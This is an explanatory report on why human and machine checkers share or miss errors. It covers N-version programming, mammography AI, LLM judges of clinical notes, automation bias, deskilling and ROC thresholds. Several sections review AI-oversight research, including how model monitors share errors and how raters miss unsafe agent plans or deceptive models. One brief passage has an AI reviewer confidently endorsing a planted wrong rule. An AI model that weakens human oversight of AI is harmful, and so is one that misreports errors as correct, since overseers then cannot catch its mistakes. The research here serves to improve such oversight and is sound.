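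A machine may catch errors that people tend to miss, which is the best theoretical reason to add a machine instead of another person. Littlewood and colleagues applied the theory to checking by considering two methods of finding faults in one program instead of two separate programs. Repeating a method always finds fewer new faults than it would if the attempts were independent, because the faults that remain are the ones that are hard to find with that method. A different method might find more. They thought that negative covariance was probably unlikely among separately written programs, and that real gains from diversity were more plausible among fault-finding methods. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the approach to a person working with a computer's advice in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*.

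### The experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

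Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. These shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave similar answers, as we would expect if difficulty caused the shared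 faults.

The cosine mistake also shows why an audit has to count the items on which errors coincide, rather than the causes they share. The mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same test because of it only eight times. Amoei and colleagues make the same point about medicine. Clinicians can fixate on a first impression, and researchers have reported similar "anchoring" in language models, but the two don't necessarily make errors on the same patients.

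The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of their writers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result applied to one problem and did not make N-version programming worthless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to prevent such failures. A person and a neural network differ far more than two students do, so the experiment can't show how many errors they share.

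### What people and machines have in common

People and machines can share errors because some tumours are faint for any reader. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by running two published AI models on the 729 Australian cancers that their panel had sorted. One model found 83% of the cancers that two radiologists had earlier missed and 90% of the others. The other model found 80% and 87%. If those figures are right, the errors overlap, because the models failed on the radiologists' missed cancers about 1.6 times as often as on the rest. But the figures imply only a weak correlation, with a phi of about 0.09 for each model, close to the value in the invented audit.

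Results may be worse in a working clinic. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on local images, half of which showed cancer, whereas fewer than one screening mammogram in 100 does. Before fine-tuning, the better model found only 68.5% of the missed cancers, compared with 78% to 82% of the others. The paper is also unclear about which images the models read. If they read the later mammogram, on which radiologists found the cancer, the 83% is weak evidence of whether the models would have caught it when radiologists missed it. For cancers that were visible at that time, s is probably between 83% and the 25% that Kelly and colleagues found for cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result.

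The models also did worse on tumours that radiologists found hard to locate precisely. The better model detected 95.5% of tumours when two radiologists had drawn almost the same box around them, and 90.8% when the boxes matched poorly. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this if some of the same images were difficult for both radiologists and software.

People and machines both miss errors when they lack the information needed to recognize them. Neither a caseworker nor an AI system can find a second job that an applicant never mentioned. In software, the missing information is often a rule. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of five short functions and gave them to four AI reviewers without saying what the code was supposed to do. One bug broke a medical coding rule that the code for an injury's external cause can't be the principal diagnosis. All four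 reviewers missed it in all five runs. A programmer with no medical billing experience would presumably miss it too.

Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. In every run, one reviewer, Claude, described the swapped values as the correct rule, while another, Gemini, caught the mistake. So one model can fill some gaps in another's knowledge. Ordinary automated tests of the intended behaviour caught all five bugs, although the test writer knew where the bugs were. The experiment is tiny and Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

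An AI system that learns from radiologists' verdicts will learn their misses as correct answers. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using biopsy-confirmed cancers, but a model trained on radiologists' opinions might share more of their errors. Language models learn from human writing, including medical text that may contain the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Amoei and colleagues consider this a plausible route to shared errors but didn't measure it.

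A clinician's opinion can also influence the model while they work on a case. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which a model and a clinician took turns diagnosing the same cases. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when the model answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A hospital could find in an audit that its doctors and model make nearly unrelated errors, then lose that advantage by including the doctor's opinion in the prompt.

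People and programs can make the same error when they check against the same wrong specification. If a hospital's guideline gives an outdated dose that is too high, a nurse and a program that both check prescriptions against it will approve the same overdose. Knight and Leveson did not think this explained their results, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in their specification. This explanation is harder to rule out in an office where the staff, the software and the people who judge the audit all use the same rulebook. These shared errors never appear in the four-cell table, and they distort estimates of how many errors remain.

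### Where the machine has a blind spot of its own

Despite these common causes, people and language models seem to fail differently. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025, cited in Amoei et al.) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor sees and hears, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller with real patients.

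A different pattern of failure is not necessarily useful. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues examined language models as checkers of AI-written medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and one with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They counted how often an AI judge scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, where guessing would give 50%.

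| Type of error | Flawed note scored lower, across eight judge designs |
|---|---|
| Added or altered fact | 79% to 94% |
| Missing fact | 50% to 63% |

In practice, a judge has only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. Among the designs that gave a score, the one that best separated the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the correct notes, which is barely better than flagging notes at random. All eight designs used the same OpenAI model and did not let it reason before answering. That probably hurt its performance, but a Gemini model showed the same gap when the researchers tried two of the designs on it.

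Fox and colleagues suspect that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to examine, because a missing fact leaves no text behind. Their most effective remedy therefore has the model list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. One version was a big improvement but still detected only 36.9% of the notes with missing facts, at a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

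The physicians in Biro's experiment did not share the machine's weakness with omissions. The clinic gains little from this difference, because omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of AI-written notes. A machine that misses nearly all errors of one kind will also miss nearly all the errors of that kind that people miss, even if the two sets of misses are uncorrelated.

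### A second model in place of a person

Some organisations use one AI model to check another, with no human checker. The evidence suggests that two models tend to share more errors than a person and a model do. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they come from the same developer's line of models.

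*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. The error correlation was 0.41 between unassisted people and models, and 0.60 between two models.

An obvious remedy for shared errors is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. They counted how often two models judging the same true-or-false claims both accepted a false one. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity using two types of *probe*, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones.

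| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both types of probe but hardly changed the number of shared errors. By the covariance formula, this is because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from chance overlap, which depends on how often each model is wrong. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average, which hid part of the benefit. After Gorbett and colleagues removed those models, mixed pairs still did at most about one percentage point better. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would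 learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

Accuracy also explains why, in their results, the two models shared fewer errors with the first type of probe than with written yes-or-no answers. Both models accepted the same 9.1% of false claims when the probes were used, compared with 13.3% for the written answers. The probes' errors were just as correlated as those of the written answers, but there were fewer of them.

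These experiments had no human participants, and both models judged ready-made claims. A model that checks another model's writing may share more of that model's errors. Models that could reason step by step also had that feature switched off, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### What separate error rates can and cannot tell a buyer

A buyer often knows how often the staff are wrong and how often the machine is wrong, but has no item-by-item comparison. Gorbett and colleagues use a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to work out how many errors the two could share:

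- The shared error rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two error rates, because every shared error is one of that checker's errors.
- It can't be lower than the two rates added together minus 100%, or lower than zero. If one checker is wrong on 70% of items and another on 60%, their errors must coincide on at least 30%.

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%, they could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 5% of items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.5% of items, so the actual rate could be up to ten times higher than independence predicts, with each checker's accuracy unchanged.

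The bounds are more informative when both checkers are poor. Physicians in Biro's experiment missed roughly 70% of omissions, and the AI judge that flagged 8.3% missed about 92%. They worked on different material, so combining their rates is only an illustration. If two checkers with those miss rates reviewed the same material, between 62% and 70% of omissions would get past both, and the figure would be 64% if their errors were unrelated. Reducing the correlation between their errors could therefore hardly help, and the clinic would need a judge that finds more omissions.

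The bounds are wide for the accurate checkers in the audit example. The clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so in 1,000 cases they could share anywhere from 0 to 75 errors. A hospital that knew only those two rates could conclude only that the model would catch between 20 and all 95 of its clinicians' errors.

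## What reviewers do with the machine's verdict

When a model is right and a clinician is wrong, the error stays in the records until the clinician reads the model's answer and changes their own.

In the invented audit, clinicians who ignore the model leave 95 errors. If they always follow it, they leave 75, the same as the model alone. If they accept half of its suggestions without being able to tell good from bad, they fix 40 of the 80 errors that it could correct and spoil 30 of the 60 answers that only they had right, which leaves 85 errors. To do better than the model alone, they have to accept its good suggestions more readily than its bad ones. If they accepted every good suggestion and rejected every bad one, only the 15 shared errors would remain.

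People fall short of this in three main ways, and each changes a different term in the formula for the residual error rate:

- *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or its silence, when their own judgement would have been better. When people act on false alarms, it raises w, the share of false alarms that spoil correct work.
- *Neglect* of good advice lowers c, the share of true flags that people act on.
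- *Relaxed effort* raises d, the extra errors that people make because the machine is there.

Reviewers can also be misled when the machine flags nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. A doctor who would have spotted a fracture alone, but passes the X-ray because the software marked nothing, makes an error of omission. That error counts towards d in the formula, but a study that records only how people respond to flags will miss it.

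### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

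The physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. If the whole drop in accuracy came from the three altered cases, they got the diagnosis right in about 62% of those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

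The trial had no group without AI, which limits what we can conclude from it about automation bias. Even doctors who use advice sensibly will do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, because some of them need the help. We don't know how many of the physicians would have reached the right diagnosis alone.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, has the same gap, but accuracy fell so far when the suggestions were wrong that the drop is hard to explain without automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.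 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. It would be surprising if very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of a set of mammograms without AI suggestions.

People might defer in this way to any earlier verdict, whoever gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The list implied a fair mark of 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 harsh, and 2 for others, which made it generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

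When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they believed an algorithm had. The paper's regression estimates the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, although the raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

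A teacher who left the harsh mark alone would be off by three points. So teachers left nearly half of the error in place even when the mark was a colleague's, and slightly more when it was labelled as the algorithm's. Much of the apparent deference to machines may be deference to any existing mark, which would also affect a human second checker who sees the first one's answer. The label effect was strongest among younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers, the people most likely to volunteer for a pilot. A given tool also doesn't have a single value of w, because the same reviewers may correct its generous mistakes and let its harsh ones stand.

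### Good advice, ignored or counted twice

Examples of reviewers neglecting the machine's verdict have been just as easy to find. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with GPT-4 in which physicians who could use the model did not do significantly better than those who used conventional resources, although the model alone outscored both groups.

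Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why this happens. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, they randomly provided an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the participants' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

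The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this happened because the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An example shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. The chance of pneumonia is now 31%. The software has detected the same shadow and also reports 31%, which adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%. This is another form of the shared-errors problem, in which agreement between two readers of the same image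 is weaker evidence than it seems.

In their model, the harm comes from double counting. Underweighting alone could never make a radiologist worse with the AI than without it, because even a little good information helps. They conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. In an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring suggests that developers could also train AI tools to concentrate on information that people are not already using.

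Reviewers in different jobs can neglect the AI's verdict for different reasons. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, participants who could see its estimate did worse than if they had just followed it. The radiologists had undervalued the AI, but these fact-checkers weighed it about right and overrated their own knowledge. Training people to trust the tool would therefore help the radiologists but would not address the fact-checkers' overconfidence.

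These experiments lasted a few hours, and habits change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

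The change could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool, which raises c, or that they stopped questioning it, which raises w. We can't tell which from agreement rates without knowing who was right. Patient mortality did not change, but few deaths depend on a disputed scan. Each radiologist also read nearly twice as many scans per month by the end of the period, which would give them a reason to challenge the tool less often.

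### Help that removes the useful corrections

Neglect and automation bias have opposite effects on accuracy, so the average can stay the same even when reviewers make different errors. In the largest study of this, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The items are typical of AI oversight work. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether a factual answer was correct. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict.

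Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Another group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, people alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
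| Accuracy on all items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, people alone | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. But on the items the model got wrong, the ones where a human check is worth having, people with the model's help were right a little over half as often as people without it.

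Shi and colleagues use two measures. The *opportunity* is the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong, and the *risk* is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong. In the invented audit, the opportunity is 6% and the risk is 8%. For Sonnet and unaided raters, they were 12.7% and 15.5%.

An ideal selector, which always picks the correct answer when either party has it, would score the model's accuracy plus the opportunity (65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%), far better than people or the model alone. When raters saw the candidate answers, the opportunity shrank to about 7% of items because they had started to make the model's mistakes. The ideal selector's score would then fall to about 72%. Real selectors did much worse than the ideal one. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, the best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer was on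 average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

For safety, the direction of the change matters too. On detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% when they worked alone to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Offering alternatives didn't protect raters much from wrong answers. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred.

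Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not causal effects of the help. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. They also grouped the items by the answers the models gave when working alone, which were not always the answers raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting raters. This difference may partly explain the worst result, a fall of 26.3 points on factual questions with Sonnet's help.

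Two data-handling errors almost changed the findings, but the researchers found and corrected both. On one dataset, leftover answers from an earlier round gave the unaided group about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so help looked harmful when it was not. On another dataset, the program that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided group's answers because of their formatting but almost none of the subtask group's, which made help look better than it was.

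Earlier experiments also found weak results for people working with AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The first comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that will keep its human checkers regardless, and it favours adding AI. The second matters to any organisation that could let the AI decide alone. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the unfavourable case is probably more common now.

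### Who answers first

NICE advises staff who use fracture software to interpret the X-ray before they see the software's result. The idea is that once they have committed to an answer, they can compare it with the machine's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

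More deference does not necessarily mean more errors, though, and the trial that directly compared the two orders found neither clearly better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while others gave theirs first. In both groups, the model then summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

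Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's output first and 82% when they made their own assessment first, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The 3-point advantage for seeing the output first had a confidence interval of −1.7 to 7.6 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most, the group that saw the output first scored 8.9 points higher.

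This makes sense if the model was the better diagnostician. It averaged 87% alone, so doctors who deferred to it usually did better. A trial in which the model was wrong more often could easily favour the other order. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. When doctors consulted the model as a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The 75% baseline came from those same doctors' first answers, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

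Order affects the model as well. In the trial mentioned earlier, the model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it went second, against 3% when it went first. Its recommended next steps included all of the doctor's in 52% of cases when it went second and 24% when it went first. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on a small sample, but it points to a weakness in the ordinary way of getting a second opinion from a language model, which is to paste in one's own conclusion and ask for comments. A clinic could keep the two opinions independent by running the model on the patient's information alone and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

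A smaller study used a similar order. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores and let them revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants rated how far they agreed with each AI score. Given one altered and one unaltered score picked at random, these ratings would identify the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error in participants' own scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after revision. But no group saw the AI's scores first, so the order may not be the reason for these results. The instructions also told participants to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. In addition, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which may have made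 scores that moved towards the AI's look more accurate than they were.

### Why a better draft gets less checking

Relaxed effort can be a reasonable response to a good machine rather than a sign of laziness. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and an error that escapes takes 600 minutes to fix later. Checking 1,000 items takes 5,000 minutes and saves 600 minutes for every error found, so it saves time overall only if there are more than about eight errors in the 1,000. In general, checking saves time only when the error rate exceeds the time a check takes divided by the time it takes to fix an escaped error.

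Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check that finds more errors the longer it continues. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is high enough, so a careful worker stops when that chance falls to a fixed threshold. The threshold is the average time needed to find an error divided by the time saved by finding it, which is the time lost if the error escapes minus the time needed to repair it. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and loses 600 if it escapes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

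| Share of drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

A much better drafting tool saves this worker a lot of time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work, until the tool is so reliable that nobody should check its drafts. Making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source, leaves fewer of them because it lowers the threshold.

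Trusting the tool too much is worse. If one draft in ten is wrong and the worker believes it is one in a hundred, they check for under a minute and let errors through in 8.5% of drafts. The timesheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but the organisation loses about 33 minutes per draft once the extra errors are counted. To avoid this, the worker must know the real error rate. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

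The same reasoning implies that a machine that checks finished human work could leave quality unchanged. In the worked example at the start, the machine and the people who act on its flags removed 40% of the errors. A worker who knows this has less reason to avoid errors, because four in ten will do no harm. If workers weigh only their own time against the harm from escaped errors, and caught errors have no consequences, they will let their error rate rise from 3% to 5%. Removing 40% of those errors brings the rate back to 3%, so the organisation gets faster work but the same quality.

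Real people care about more than this. A surgeon, for example, may dislike being corrected and may be liable for what the machine misses. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when nobody would check after them, which is the best sign that the effect exists, though their second checker was a person. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the accuracy of their own judgments. So there is evidence that d is above zero, but little evidence that it is large enough to cancel the benefit.

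In October 2026, Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafting AI's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though it tended to check either everything or nothing. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This result matters for anyone who uses one AI to check another, but human reviewers may behave differently.

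### Evidence instead of verdicts

If people copy a machine's conclusion too readily, one remedy is to withhold it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of helping online raters judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. The study concentrated on the 280 it was least sure about. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of those, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%.

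| What each rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Arguments for both answers | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the evidence was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The full explanation with a verdict was the most persuasive in both cases, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters with evidence decided the other 280.

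In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unaided accuracy on the whole set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. A display that does well in a pilot with newcomers could therefore make the same staff less accurate once they have some practice.

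Showing reviewers arguments on both sides has had mixed results. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them. Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, found that such arguments made people more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. This makes them a poor choice with an accurate model, but a better one where its rare mistakes would do serious harm.

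In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants could research the questions online. They became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. Evidence helped the raters in the other experiment, who had not seen the AI's verdict. People who already know the answer they are checking may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

Telling people when to be suspicious may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the earlier design with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal summarising three other language models' ratings of the advice. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others,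 with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The traffic light not only changes the reader's attitude but also adds assessments from three more models. Those models probably had an easier task in the *Mitigating Automation Bias* trial than they would have in a clinic, because the researchers had planted the errors. Other models share many of the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, so the light might stay green for those.

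A general warning takes less effort but may achieve less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who had not been warned. But people who notice errors may not correct them. People who accepted the biased advice more freely, and so made more mistakes, tended to rate it as more helpful, so a staff survey is a bad way to find out whether a checking tool works.

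### Skill after months with the machine

All of these experiments assume that people's own ability is the same with or without the machine. Relying on the machine for months might reduce that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that highlights such growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

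These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the centres' workload had also grown. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in total, with and without AI, in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Different patients could also explain some of the fall. Even with the software switched on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had any AI. Randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, so something other than skill had probably changed too.

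If part of the loss is real, it raises e, the error rate of people working alone, which would distort later studies. Suppose a hospital tests its software after a year of use by turning it off on alternate days. On the days without it, doctors who have grown used to the software may make more errors than they did before the hospital adopted it, so the software would seem to prevent errors that it had helped to cause.

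## Fewer errors, or different errors

A hospital might correctly report that its staff miss fewer errors since it installed a machine, yet its finished work might be no better. A falling count of missed errors can conceal three other changes:

- *Threshold shift*: people or machines flag items on weaker evidence, so they miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.
- *Substitution*: old errors disappear and new kinds replace them, for instance when someone accepts a correction that is itself wrong.
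- *Severity shift*: many trivial errors disappear and the grave ones stay.

AI assistance can also lower the threshold for approval. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters approved more of the AI agents' plans, both safe and unsafe, when they had a model's help.

### Moving along one curve

Suppose a program gives every report a suspicion score, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which the program flags a report. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (the share of correct items that the checker flags) at every possible threshold. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and a better checker's curve bends further towards the top left corner, which represents catching every error with no false alarms.

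The area under the curve measures how well a checker tells wrong items from correct ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect checker.

The table shows results for one hypothetical program on 10,000 reports, 100 of which are wrong. The scores for correct and wrong reports form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the area under the ROC curve is about 0.965 at every setting.

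| Setting | False alarm rate | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Strict | 1% | 59 | 41 | 99 | 98.6% |
| Medium | 5% | 82 | 18 | 495 | 94.9% |
| Lenient | 10% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 90.0% |

Switching from strict to lenient cuts missed errors by three quarters but adds 891 false alarms, and the program is no better at recognising errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise the reduction without mentioning the false alarms. Only a higher curve, with more errors caught at the same false alarm rate, would show that the program had improved.

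Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not useful here because the program that never flags anything scores highest. Even a much better program, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, would score lower, at 98.9%. Accuracy also stays the same if a checker catches 50 more errors and raises 50 more false alarms, so it can't reveal a threshold shift. It can't reveal a severity shift either, because it counts a misspelling and a missed tumour as one error each.

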